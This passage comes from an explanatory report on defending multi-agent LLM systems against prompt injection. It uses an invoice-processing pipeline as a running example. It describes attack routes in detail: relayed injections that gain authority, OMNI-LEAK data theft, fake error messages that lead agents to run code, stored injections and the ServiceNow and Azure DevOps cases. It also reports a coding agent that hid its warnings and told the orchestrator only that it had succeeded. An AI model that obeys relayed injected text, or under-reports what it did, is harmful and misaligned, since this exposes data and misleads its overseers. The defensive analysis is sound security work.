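The most important way for the Checker to differ from the Collector is to use a different source. If the Collector takes an account number from a supplier's website and the Checker opens the same page, the Checker will confirm whatever the page lists. A second website may not help if it copied the number from the first. Calling the supplier at the phone number already on file, or asking the bank to confirm who holds the account, can reveal an error on the page.

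*Hallucination Cascade* offers some indirect evidence for using outside sources. A single model that could look up documents before it answered (retrieval-augmented generation) had a factual accuracy of 0.815, compared with 0.792 for a model working alone and 0.769 for a three-model chain. Another table gives 0.798 for the retrieval method, which is still the highest of the three. The chain, however, had the lowest hallucination score. Access to documents seems to have preserved true details that the chain tended to lose, but the experiment tested writing with documents, not checking another model's work.

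Using a different model should also help, because two copies of one model are likely to misread the same smudged digit in the same way. Jamshidi and colleagues mention the known concern that a language model used as an evaluator can share the failures of the model it judges. When they had the same model revise its own answer, the hallucination score was 0.371, compared with 0.272 for a chain of three different models. But that chain appears to have ended with LLaMA, the model with the lowest score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mixing models.

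Using a different model as the verifier also doesn't help when the source is wrong. Two models that correctly read 4417 from a forged invoice will agree, but both will be wrong about Halden Paper's account.

None of these results gives the company a value for $b$. The company could estimate one by confirming the correct values for a sample of entries by phone, then counting how often the Collector and the Checker are wrong about the same entry. If the Collector errs on 4% of entries, the Checker errs on 5%, and their errors are independent, both would be expected to be wrong on 0.2% of entries, or 20 in 10,000. If both were wrong on 150 in 10,000, they would almost certainly share a source or a weakness.

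Finally, the verifier needs the original material, because a summary may leave out a detail such as the unclear scan. *Hallucination Cascade* found that answers that had moved further from the original question also tended to contain more hallucinations. It suggests that later models may treat the altered content as valid context.

If the Checker sees the Collector's answer along with the invoice, it may not form an independent opinion. In the earlier comparison of 18 models, some that resisted forged documents readily accepted another agent's claim. The company could instead have the Checker read the account number from the invoice before it sees the Collector's version, then use ordinary code to compare the two. That would catch many copying errors, but it would also expose the Checker to any instructions hidden in the invoice.

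Even an independent verifier is only one part of a working team. Kim and colleagues cite work by Cemri and colleagues that identified 14 ways multi-agent systems fail.

### Asking several agents the same question

A company could also give the same task to several Collectors and keep the majority answer. If three Collectors each err independently on 4% of entries, at least two of them will be wrong on about 0.47%, or 47 entries in 10,000. In many of those cases the wrong answers will differ, leaving no majority, and an employee can look at the record. But if all the errors come from a shared source, the three Collectors will agree on 400 wrong entries.

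Taking a majority is harder when the answers are paragraphs of text, because two correct answers may use different words. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) propose SecMAS for this problem in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. They designed it for teams in which an attacker controls some of the agents and tailors their answers to the way the system combines responses. SecMAS adapts a rule from federated learning, in which many computers train one model together and some may send false updates.

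Suppose $m$ agents answer the same question and at most $f$ of them are malicious. SecMAS chooses an answer in three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compares every pair of answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
2. For each answer, it finds the $m - f - 2$ other answers that are most similar and adds up those similarities.
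3. It selects the answer with the highest total.

With ten agents and $f = 2$, each answer's total comes from its six closest neighbours, which leaves out three of the other nine answers. At most two agents are malicious, so at least one of those three answers is honest. Each of the six neighbours is at least as similar to the answer being scored as that honest answer is, so malicious agents can't lower an honest answer's total below what agreement among honest agents would give it.

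Wang and colleagues prove that the selected answer will be close to the correct one if the honest answers are. If every honest answer has a similarity above $1 - \epsilon$ to the correct answer, the selected answer has a similarity above

$$1 - C^2\epsilon, \qquad C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}$$

This holds even if a malicious agent wrote the selected answer, because that answer could be selected only if it was very similar to the honest ones. The proof requires $m - 2f - 1$ to be positive, so the malicious agents must be a minority. It also assumes that honest answers cluster around the correct one and that larger deviations are increasingly unlikely.

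For ten agents and $f = 2$, $C^2$ is about 10.2. If the honest answers are all within 0.01 of perfect similarity, the selected answer has a similarity of at least 0.90. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the answers vary. In the experiments without an attack, the systems' final answers averaged only about 0.78 similarity to the reference answers (converted from the paper's scale of 0 to 1). If honest answers to a single question varied that much, the bound would fall below −1, the lowest possible similarity, and guarantee nothing. The test results are therefore stronger evidence for SecMAS than the proof is.

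Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS and alternatives to it on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each system had four groups of ten agents, and the attacker controlled two agents in one group. In one alternative, other language models scored each answer and the system chose the highest-scoring one. An attacker with full knowledge of that system caused a wrong final answer in 90% to 94% of tasks. Against SecMAS, the same kind of attacker succeeded in 0% to 2%. Without an attack, SecMAS performed about as well as the alternatives.

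The comparison suggests that a verifier can be easier to mislead when it judges each answer separately. The attacks on the other methods became less successful as the agents used a wider range of models.

The company has to choose $f$ in advance, and too low a value can leave SecMAS vulnerable, as happened with two malicious agents and $f$ set to 1. Raising $f$ made little difference to ordinary performance, so Wang and colleagues recommend setting it to $m/2 - 1$, which is 4 for a group of ten. One weakness of the experiment is that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and reference answers, judged whether the attacks had succeeded, and was one of the six models the agents used. Claude Opus 5 checked the reference answers, but any mistakes the two models share could have gone unnoticed.

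### When most of the agents read the same false page

SecMAS protects against a dishonest minority, but a majority of agents can be honest and still be wrong. Suppose a fake website lists 4417 as Halden Paper's account number, and a search engine ranks that site above the real one. Seven of ten Collectors open the fake site and report 4417. The other three find the real site and report 2086.

Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same account and 0.9 if they don't. With $f = 2$, each answer's total is the sum of its similarities to six neighbours. An answer with 4417 has six identical neighbours, so its total is 6. An answer with 2086 has only two, so its total is $2 + 4 \times 0.9 = 5.6$. SecMAS selects 4417 because its total is higher. Raising $f$ to 4 doesn't help, because the totals become 4 and 3.8.

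None of the ten agents in this example is malicious. They accurately reported what they had read, but most of their answers were far from the truth, which violates the assumption behind the proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not hold when honest agents perform badly. In their attacks, an attacker controlled some of the agents, while the others could still work out the right answer. Someone who publishes a convincing false page can mislead agents without controlling any of them.

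The similarity measure may also miss errors in account numbers. Two records that differ only in the last four digits have almost the same text, so an embedding model may rate them as nearly identical. A selected answer could then score very close to the correct one and still send the payment to the wrong account. The company should use ordinary code to check that account numbers match exactly.

It should also count sources instead of agents. One Collector could read the invoice, another could use the supplier's earlier correspondence, and an employee could phone the number on file. If the software labeled each answer with its origin, the seven Collectors that opened the fake website would count as one vote.

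## How injected instructions pass between agents

A false account number can reach the payments database even when every agent does its job properly. But a planted instruction has to change what an agent does, for instance by making it skip a check or add a false claim to a message. The Collector can't change an account, so a fraudster's instruction also has to affect the Writer.

### Four stages of an attack

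The hidden text in the forged Halden Paper invoice has to get through four stages:

1. Entry: the fraudster puts the text where an agent will read it. Here that is an invoice, but a web page or a free-text field in a database would also work.
2. Adoption: the Collector reads the invoice and treats the hidden text as part of its task.
3. Relay: the Collector's message to the Checker repeats the false claim that the registry check is complete, along with the request to replace the account. The Checker accepts both and passes them on.
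4. Action: the Writer, which has permission to change accounts, replaces 2086 with 4417.

Injected instructions are hard to keep out because the company wants suppliers to send invoices, and an employee who looks at them may see nothing wrong. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found that about 70% of planted instructions on the web were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata.

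Injected instructions can also reach an agent through its tools. Each tool comes with a description that the agent reads to learn how to call it, and a dishonest publisher can hide instructions there, which is called tool poisoning. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security vendor Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the tool servers it had flagged between July and October 2026. Those servers were already under suspicion, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is among all tools.

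Agents can relay an injected instruction without adopting it. In Cheng and Tsao's email experiment, most of the Reader's summaries contained injected content, but the Actor almost never sent the email the attacker wanted. An agent can also adopt an instruction and pass on only its effect. If the Collector marks the record as "registry check complete", the Checker receives a false claim that contains none of the attacker's wording.

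### Why a copied instruction gains authority

Text in the tool role should carry less authority than a user's request, but text can change roles when one agent passes it to another. The Collector receives the invoice as tool output. It then writes a message to the Checker, which the software typically delivers in the user role because it contains the Checker's task. Any sentence copied from the invoice now carries the authority of a user's request, although no person has approved it.

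| Where the planted sentence is | Its role | What the agent reading it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collector's context window | Tool output | Fetch web pages |
| Checker's context window | User's request | Query the registry |
| Writer's context window | User's request | Change accounts |

The planted sentence also reaches agents with more dangerous permissions as it moves down the chain. When it reaches the Writer, it has the highest rank that anyone outside the company's development team can normally give.

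Passing one agent's output to another as a user message weakens one of the main defences against prompt injection. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in tool output, but they also train it to follow the user's instructions. A model that distinguishes perfectly between the two roles would still obey a planted instruction that arrives in the user role.

In a system with an orchestrator, injected text usually passes from one specialist to the orchestrator and then to another specialist. The first specialist's reply reaches the orchestrator as tool output, and the text's rank rises only when the orchestrator copies part of that reply into a task for another specialist. The planted email instruction got past CaMeL this way in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

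### The odds of reaching the Writer

A simple model shows how the arrangement of the agents affects these attacks. Suppose that each agent that reads the planted text has a 0.6 chance of adopting it, and passes it on only if it does. In a chain where each agent sees only the previous agent's message, the Writer sees the text only if the Collector and the Checker have both adopted it. The probability that all three adopt it is

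$$0.6^3 = 0.216$$

Now suppose that the three agents share their full history, so each one reads the invoice text directly. The probability that at least one adopts it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^3 = 0.936$$

These two results describe different events, so they exaggerate the effect of sharing the history. The table compares the same events in both arrangements.

| Event | Messages to the next agent only | Shared history |
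|---|---|---|
| At least one agent adopts the text | 0.6 | 0.936 |
| The Writer adopts the text | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| All three agents adopt the text | 0.216 | 0.216 |

The second row matters most for the register because only the Writer can change an account. Sharing the history nearly triples the risk in that row. The first row would matter more in a system where every agent can do harm.

All these figures assume that agents that have read the text adopt it independently of one another. But three agents that run on the same model probably have the same weaknesses. If they always adopted or rejected the text together, every figure in the table would be 0.6, and the chain would give no protection.

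The model also uses the same probability for every agent, which ignores the higher rank that planted text gains when one agent passes it to the next as a user's request. Suppose each agent adopts planted text from a tool 5% of the time. If all three agents adopted the text at that rate, $0.05^3$, or one attack in 8,000, would get through. But if the Checker and the Writer receive the text as a user's request and adopt it 90% of the time, the rate is $0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or about one in 25.

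*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compared teams whose agents saw the full message history with teams whose agents saw only part of it, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old models. The first agent in each team read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents refined its output. The planted text included an instruction for each agent to copy the text into its own message. These attacks succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the history, because the attack ended if any one agent failed to copy the text.

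That drop is smaller than the fall from 0.6 to 0.216 in the simple model, possibly because later agents tended to adopt the text once the first agent had. When messages were restricted, planted text that did not copy itself had trouble getting past two agents. But when agents shared a history, it was more effective than self-copying text at stealing data from larger teams, because copying was one more step that could fail.

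GPT-4o was also easier to attack overall than the weaker GPT-3.5. When an attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the planted text, while GPT-3.5 had more often tried to follow it and made a mistake, such as copying it incompletely. Lee and Tiwari conclude that a more capable model can do more damage once an attacker controls it.

### OMNI-LEAK: stealing data through a privileged user

Access control should limit what a successful injection can do. Naik and colleagues tested this with an orchestrator, a SQL agent that queried an employee database and a notification agent that sent emails. The database had a public table, which included each employee's department, and a private table with social security numbers. The SQL agent could query the private table only for privileged users. For anyone else, it could not even find out that the table existed. An attacker without the privilege therefore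 couldn't get the numbers by asking for them, however the request was worded.

The attacker instead planted text in the department field of the public table. Naik and colleagues don't specify how it got there, but suggest an entry-level employee who can add rows, or a customer complaint that software files automatically. The attack then ran as follows:

1. A privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department an employee worked in.
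2. The SQL agent queried the public table and read the planted text along with the answer.
3. It fetched the social security numbers, which the privileged user was allowed to see.
4. It returned them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to the attacker's address.
5. The orchestrator gave that task to the notification agent, which sent the email.

The SQL agent had no information about the notification agent and didn't need any. Once the SQL agent's reply contained the request, the orchestrator found an agent that could carry it out.

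The researchers wrote ten planted texts, each in two versions. One version named the private table and its columns, and the other assumed the attacker didn't know those names. They tried each version with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database, ten times each, which made 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a theft only if the right numbers reached the right address. The table shows the expected number of questions per theft for the small, medium and large databases, in that order.

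| Model | Attacker knows the table names | Attacker doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| o4-mini | 500, none, none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | none |

Four of the five models, all from mid-2025, leaked data at least once. Each number in the table comes from 500 runs, so o4-mini's 500 means one theft. The paper's appendix gives 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1-mini and 33 instead of 17 for Gemini on the small database. Its breakdown by attack type fits the lower figures, and neither difference changes which models leaked. Hiding the table names made GPT-4.1 two to three times harder to exploit but hardly protected GPT-4.1-mini. Database size had no consistent effect.

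Naik and colleagues point out that even at a rate of one theft in 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days. If each person asked one question a day and every answer involved the planted text, the chance of at least one theft in five days would be $1 - (499/500)^{500}$, or about 63%.

Failed attacks can still disrupt ordinary work. When the attacker didn't know the table names, o4-mini never leaked the numbers, but its share of correct answers fell from 100% to between 76% and 90%. A company might first notice an attack through unexplained wrong answers.

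#### Where the resistant model failed

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the injected instructions only in the systems that could send email. The researchers also tested a SQL agent alone and a SQL agent with an orchestrator, neither of which had a notification agent to send email. In these tests, the planted text was an instruction to copy the private numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. When the attacker knew the table names, Claude Sonnet 4 complied about once every 9 to 15 questions in both systems.

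In its logs from the email tests, the model labeled the planted text a malicious injection. In a log from the copying tests, it treated almost the same text as a technical obstacle to work around. Naik and colleagues suggest that training on phishing may have taught the model to treat unfamiliar email addresses as suspicious, but they call this only a hypothesis. An attack on the register would be more like the copying tests, because it would involve changing a record and wouldn't need an email address.

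Adding an orchestrator sometimes made the copying attack easier. When the attacker didn't know the table names, each theft took 12 to 42 questions against GPT-4.1-mini as a single SQL agent, but only 8 to 13 with an orchestrator. Claude Sonnet 4 never complied as a single agent, but with an orchestrator it complied once every 78 to 500 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder to attack. A company therefore can't use tests of a single agent to predict how safe a team of agents running the same model will be.

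A resistant orchestrator also gave little protection to weaker specialists. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as both specialists, the email attack succeeded once every 6 to 16 questions. The SQL agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator never received the original wording, which it might have recognized as an attack. With the models swapped, the attack usually failed on every question and never succeeded more than once in 84 questions. In the register, this suggests using the most resistant model for the Collector, which reads the attacker's original text.

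#### Why access control held and still failed

Throughout the experiment, the database allowed privileged users to access the private table and blocked unprivileged ones. During the theft, the SQL agent was working for a privileged user, so the access rule permitted the database to return the numbers. The notification agent was also allowed to send email.

The rule limited who could read the private table, but no rule limited where the numbers could go afterwards. The system also could not tell whether a query came from the user's question or from a row in the public table. Complete mediation requires identifying the source of every request, but the database could identify only the user who had started the session, not the attacker who had written the request.

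The SQL agent was a confused deputy, like the register's Writer when it acts on a forged invoice. A check on the delegated task itself would have to compare it with the user's original request.

### Disguising an instruction as an error message

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack on the way an orchestrator decides what to do next. Specialist agents report completed tasks and errors to the orchestrator, which adjusts its plan accordingly. The researchers planted a fake error message in a file or web page, with a supposed fix that involved running the attacker's code. The agent that read the message reported the error, and the orchestrator, still trying to complete the user's request, told another agent to apply the fix.

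In tests on three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, attacks using a malicious web page succeeded between 45% and 64% of the time, averaged over models. The paper's separate results for each model give somewhat higher averages, from 49% to 77%. Ordinary prompt injections succeeded at most 1% of the time against the same systems.

GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but teams of agents using GPT-4o ran the same kind of code in 58% to 90% of trials when they encountered it through a web page. A model's refusal of a harmful request therefore doesn't guarantee that a team using that model will refuse the same action. All the models tested are from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

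Sometimes an agent recognised the danger but didn't report it. In several runs, a coding agent wrote warnings next to the malicious code but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code. The warnings did not reach the orchestrator, just as the Collector's note about an unclear scan was lost at a handoff.

Teams that took turns in a fixed order were also vulnerable, so the register's fixed chain would not prevent this kind of attack on its own. However, the Writer can only use its database tool, so a false error message might lead it to make a wrong update but could not make it run an attacker's program.

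### Instructions stored in the database

In a stored injection, planted text waits in a database or an agent's memory until an agent reads it. A pipeline that writes data can itself store the text. Suppose the register has a notes field and an invoice from Halden Paper includes a planted instruction among its delivery notes. The Collector copies the notes, the Checker finds nothing in the company registry to contradict them, and the Writer saves them. No agent follows the instruction, so nothing seems wrong. Three months later, an employee asks another agent to summarise the supplier records, and that agent reads the instruction in the company's own database.

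Stored injection can reach agents that never open outside documents, so an agent that reads only the register still needs a "Yes" under "reads untrusted text" in the permission table.

Data that one agent stores and another reads can also create a route that the pipeline's original diagram lacked. The fixed chain had no route from the Writer back to the Collector, so an attacker could not use an invoice to export the payments database. If the Writer keeps a list of suppliers to recheck and the Collector reads it, the list creates that route. A planted instruction could get the Writer to put account numbers in the list, and the Collector could then send them out in a web request.

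Lee and Tiwari studied planted text in agents' memories by simulating a small town of agents that talked in pairs. One agent started with the attacker's instructions. When the text also got agents to rate it as an important memory, they were more likely to retrieve it later, and it reached all agents in a town of 10 in about five turns and in a town of 50 in about eleven. Without the manipulated ratings, it soon died out.

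#### ServiceNow and Azure DevOps

The security company AppOmni found that stored injection worked against ServiceNow, a commercial platform for company support tickets and other records (The Hacker News, November 2025). ServiceNow's agents could discover one another and pass on tasks they couldn't complete themselves. By default, agents that shared a chat channel belonged to the same team, and every published agent was discoverable.

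Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, created a ServiceNow user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. He put an instruction in the description of one of that user's tickets. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent brought in a second agent that could read and update records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

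The agents ran with the administrator's permissions because ServiceNow, by default, gives an agent the rights of the person who starts the task. As in OMNI-LEAK, the attacker only had to wait for a user with more access. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role.

ServiceNow said that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported in early 2026 that agent discovery was still on by default. AppOmni recommends that a person approve privileged actions and that companies split agents into smaller teams. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents, so it benefits from customers' concern. However, its account of the default settings is specific enough for customers to check.

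The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a similar problem with a single agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects, lets an agent act with a user's permissions. Researchers at Manifold Security hid an instruction in the description of a proposed code change. The Azure DevOps website didn't display the instruction, but the MCP server passed it to the reviewer's agent. The agent then read a confidential page in another project and posted it as a comment that the attacker could see.

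Microsoft already had a defence against this that marks external text so the model can distinguish it from instructions. The server applied it to wiki pages and build logs, but not to descriptions of code changes. The attack also required the agent to run tools without asking the reviewer for approval.

In both demonstrations, the agents wrote the data to a ticket or a comment that the attacker was already allowed to read, so the attacks didn't need email. A company that removes its agents' email tools should therefore also check whether outsiders can read anything the agents write.

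### The agent-to-agent reports of October 2026

In October 2026, several news outlets reported on work by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. In the reported attacks, one agent receives a malicious instruction and passes it to another as an ordinary task. The second agent trusts the first because both belong to the same organisation. Syed calls this "protocol pivoting" because the attacker enters through one communication system and exploits another system's trust in it. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) names JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7, the database company Weaviate and French government bodies among those affected.

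*Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, a French report, says that the affected organisations acknowledged vulnerabilities related to MCP. It describes the attacks as proofs of concept, so they show that such attacks are possible but don't establish that criminals have carried them out.

The best-documented flaw was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases and scored 8 out of 10 for severity. The tool could follow a web redirect to an address inside the company's network without properly checking the destination. Google fixed this with ordinary code that blocks unsafe addresses. A flaw at Rapid7 scored only 2.7. These flaws are partly conventional software bugs, and the scores don't measure how often one agent obeys another.

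Researchers also disagree about whether the attack is new. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* cites Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who considers it a form of prompt injection. According to the report, a command can gain authority when one agent passes it to another, because the second agent trusts the first and may carry out a command it would have refused from the attacker. Syed (2026) points out in a June draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, that the MCP specification sets no binding security requirements. Each company therefore has to decide what its agents should check.

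### How common planted instructions are and how often they work

Two surveys in April 2026 looked for planted instructions on the public web. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched an archive of web pages for phrases typical of such instructions, used a language model to classify the results and had people review them. Most of the instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI systems away. Some tried to steal data or delete files, but these were unsophisticated. The number classified as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't report the starting number.

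Khodayari and colleagues give fuller counts. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Website operators had added about 81% of the instructions, often to protect their content or detect AI visitors. Both surveys searched for known phrases, so they would miss an attack in unfamiliar wording. Neither had access to private invoices, where the register's attacker would put the instructions.

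Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions worked by having 13 models summarise pages that contained them. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, such as the markup that separates a comment from the main text, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A Collector that converts every page and invoice to plain text before reading it may therefore be removing information that would help it resist injected instructions.

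These rates are much lower than those in the experiments on multi-agent systems, partly because nobody had adapted the instructions to a particular target. OMNI-LEAK's planted texts targeted a specific kind of data, and for the weakest model they succeeded at least once in every nine questions. The web figures also don't cover models released after April 2026 and measure only whether the first agent adopts the text. A company that wants a rate for the register has to plant test instructions in its own invoices and count how many change what the Writer does.

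## Limiting what one agent can say to another

The company can decide what the messages between its own agents may contain. If no message field can hold a sentence, the Collector can't pass text hidden in an invoice to the Writer as an instruction.

### A message made of typed fields

A typed message has fixed fields, and ordinary code checks every value before the next agent reads it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* describes a design in which an agent that reads untrusted text can send only four kinds of value to an agent with permissions: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. An attacker can't spell out a new command in any of them. The agent with permissions can still send free text to the other agent, as long as that agent has no permissions to misuse.

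Suppose Halden Paper is supplier 3107, its account on file is 48772086, and the forged invoice gives 29694417. The Collector's message could look like this:

| Field | Value | What the code accepts | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier ID | 3107 | A number already in the register | A name, a sentence or an unknown ID |
| Account number | 29694417 | Eight digits that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97 | 29694471, which has two digits swapped, or anything with letters |
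| Invoice date | 2026-09-28 | A real date in the past 90 days | 31 September, "today" or a date next year |
| Source | 12 | The number of a document that the software saw the Collector open | A web address, or a document the Collector never opened |

International bank account numbers use the same division by 97. Changing one digit changes the number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten. Swapping two different neighbouring digits changes it by 9 times their difference, times a power of ten. Neither amount is divisible by 97, so the remainder always changes and the check catches the mistake. About one in 97 random numbers would still pass.

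The source field holds a number because a web address is free text, and a fraudster could publish a page whose address ends in "registry-check-complete-update-account". The bug-fixing agent in the type-directed paper treats file names similarly. The reading agent gives a file's position in a list, and code looks up its path. The next agent can safely read that path because it comes from the user's own code repository. But an outsider may have chosen the web address, so the Writer should see only the number 12.

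Long lists of numbers could bring back the problem, because numbers can stand for letters. The paper therefore limits how many values a list may hold.

In the paper's tests on agents for shopping, scheduling meetings and fixing bugs, this approach reduced the attack success rate to zero for all three. In the shopping agent, a reader turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, and the agent that buys the product sees the median scores and the number of reviews. The bug-fixing agent needs more context than scores can convey, so a planner writes three possible repair plans without seeing the bug report. A judge that has seen the report then picks the best plan, but can return only that plan's number.

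The paper's defense is not meant to stop false information. The forged Halden Paper invoice passes all four checks in the table. Using a typed message blocks the false claim that the registry check is complete, but the Writer still needs another reason to refuse the new account.

### A reader with no permissions

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a way to put a number on what an attacker can still do through a restricted message. L3M is software from Amazon that runs agents and enforces their permissions. One of its examples is an agent that sorts bug reports and needs information from a web page that anyone can edit. It uses a quarantined reader, an agent that sees the untrusted page but has no permissions:

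1. An ordinary program fetches the page.
2. The program starts a new agent with no access to project files or the network, and gives it the page and one question: does this report a regression in the parser?
3. The program converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply, a failure or a timeout becomes "unclear".
4. The sorting agent receives that one word, and the program discards the reader.

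The page may take over the reader completely, but it can change only which of the three words comes out. One bit is the information in the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and a choice among $n$ answers carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Each call therefore gives the page at most

$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

of influence over the sorting agent.

This limit holds only if the program fixes the three answers before it fetches the page, and if the sorting agent learns nothing from the call's timing or failures. If the sorting agent could see how long the reader took, a hijacked reader could send extra information by answering quickly or slowly. The sorting agent must also never open the page itself. The limit applies to each call, so 20 calls could carry almost 32 bits. L3M provides the parts for this design but doesn't require developers to use it. Eisenach and colleagues derive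 the limit by argument and don't test it against attacks.

A message of only a few bits can still do a lot of harm. Eisenach and colleagues point out that even a "no" can be wrong. Suppose the register's reader answers whether an invoice asks for a new bank account. If "yes" made the Writer change the account, a fraudster would only need to get the reader to say "yes". If "yes" and "unclear" both lead an employee to phone the supplier, the worst a hijacked reader can do is answer "no", which leaves the old account in place. The company should therefore choose a menu of answers that each lead to an outcome it could accept even if an attacker picked the answer. The account field in the typed message fails this test because it allows about a million valid numbers, or 20 bits, including the fraudster's.

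#### Limiting what leaves

The same reasoning applies to private data on its way out. In another L3M example, one agent can read a company's private source code but has no network access. It sends questions to a researcher agent, which can search the web but can't read the code. Let $S$ be the source code, $M$ everything the private agent sends, $E$ everything the researcher sends out, and $Z$ the public information that the researcher uses. If $M$ always has a fixed length of $k$ bytes, then

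$$I(S;E \mid Z) \le I(S;M \mid Z) \le H(M \mid Z) \le 8k \text{ bits}$$

Here $I$ is the information that one quantity reveals about another, and $H$ is the most that $M$ could reveal about anything. The researcher can't leak more about the code than it received, however many pages it opens. The message length has to be fixed because a varying length would itself carry information, and the number and timing of messages can carry information too. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

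Typed fields may still leak data. The list of suppliers to recheck, described earlier, created a route from the Writer back to the Collector. Restricting that list to supplier IDs stops the Writer from putting account numbers in it directly, but a hijacked Writer could still encode them in its choice of suppliers. In a register of 10,000 suppliers, each ID can carry up to 13.3 bits, so two IDs are enough for a 20-bit account number. An outsider would have to see which suppliers' websites the Collector visited to decode it. Having ordinary code pick the suppliers on a fixed schedule, instead of the Writer, would close this route.

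### From two models to design patterns

The quarantined reader comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). His design has a privileged model, which has tools and receives only trusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes information between them. It may pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only after checking that the output is a category from a fixed list and contains nothing else. L3M's three-word menu is an example of such a list.

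Willison also warned that chaining models doesn't remove an attack, because the attack can pass through one model's output to the next model. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through would defeat it.

Two years later, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) included his design among six in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. One of the others, the map-reduce pattern, suits a company that receives many invoices. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice, then another agent emails the matching files to the accounting department. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted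 as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats any other file.

The register needs an extra rule to get the same benefit. An invoice that takes over the reader could make it put any supplier's ID in its typed message, so a stranger's invoice could change Halden Paper's account. Code can prevent some of this by comparing the sender's email address with the one on file for that supplier.

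### Names, descriptions and placeholders

Some fields can't come from a fixed list. A new supplier's name is not yet in the register, and a delivery note could contain almost anything.

A length limit helps, but short instructions can still fit within it. For a coding agent that reads untrusted documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting function names to 30 characters, among other formatting rules. They consider an injection unlikely to get through if the rules are strict enough. However, "Approve all pending changes" has only 27 characters. A rule against spaces would make that phrase harder to read, but a model could probably still interpret it if underscores replaced the spaces.

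A placeholder avoids this problem by letting an agent pass text along without reading it. The agent handles a token such as $\texttt{NAME\_1}$, and trusted code substitutes the real text at the last moment. The company could add a new supplier like this:

1. A quarantined reader extracts the supplier's name from the invoice, and code stores it as $\texttt{NAME\_1}$.
2. The Checker asks for a registry search on $\texttt{NAME\_1}$. Code inserts the real name, runs the search and returns "match", "no match" or "several matches".
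3. The Writer asks the database tool to create a supplier called $\texttt{NAME\_1}$. Code inserts the real name as it saves the record.

Neither the Checker nor the Writer reads the supplier's name, so an instruction in the name can't reach them, but they also can't use any useful information in it. For example, the Writer wouldn't notice that the name of a new supplier, Haldon Paper, is suspiciously similar to an existing supplier's, so code or another quarantined reader has to compare the names.

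Placeholders protect an agent only until some part of the system replaces them with the real text. In the earlier attack on three CaMeL agents, a placeholder in the orchestrator's request would probably have kept the planted instruction away from the notification agent's planning model. In the register, the new supplier's name is saved in the database, where it can become a stored injection. Any agent that later reads the record therefore also needs a placeholder in place of the name.

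Harmful text can also reach people. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a quarantined model that drafts an email, which the main model sends without reading. The draft could contain hidden private data or a new injection aimed at a colleague's assistant. A plain placeholder also doesn't record where its value came from, but CaMeL adds that record.

### When the other agent belongs to another company

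A company can impose typed messages on its own agents, but it can't do so when a supplier's agent starts writing to the Collector. Reid and colleagues organise the risks of multi-agent systems around this difference in a framework that the Australian government funded. It has three tiers:

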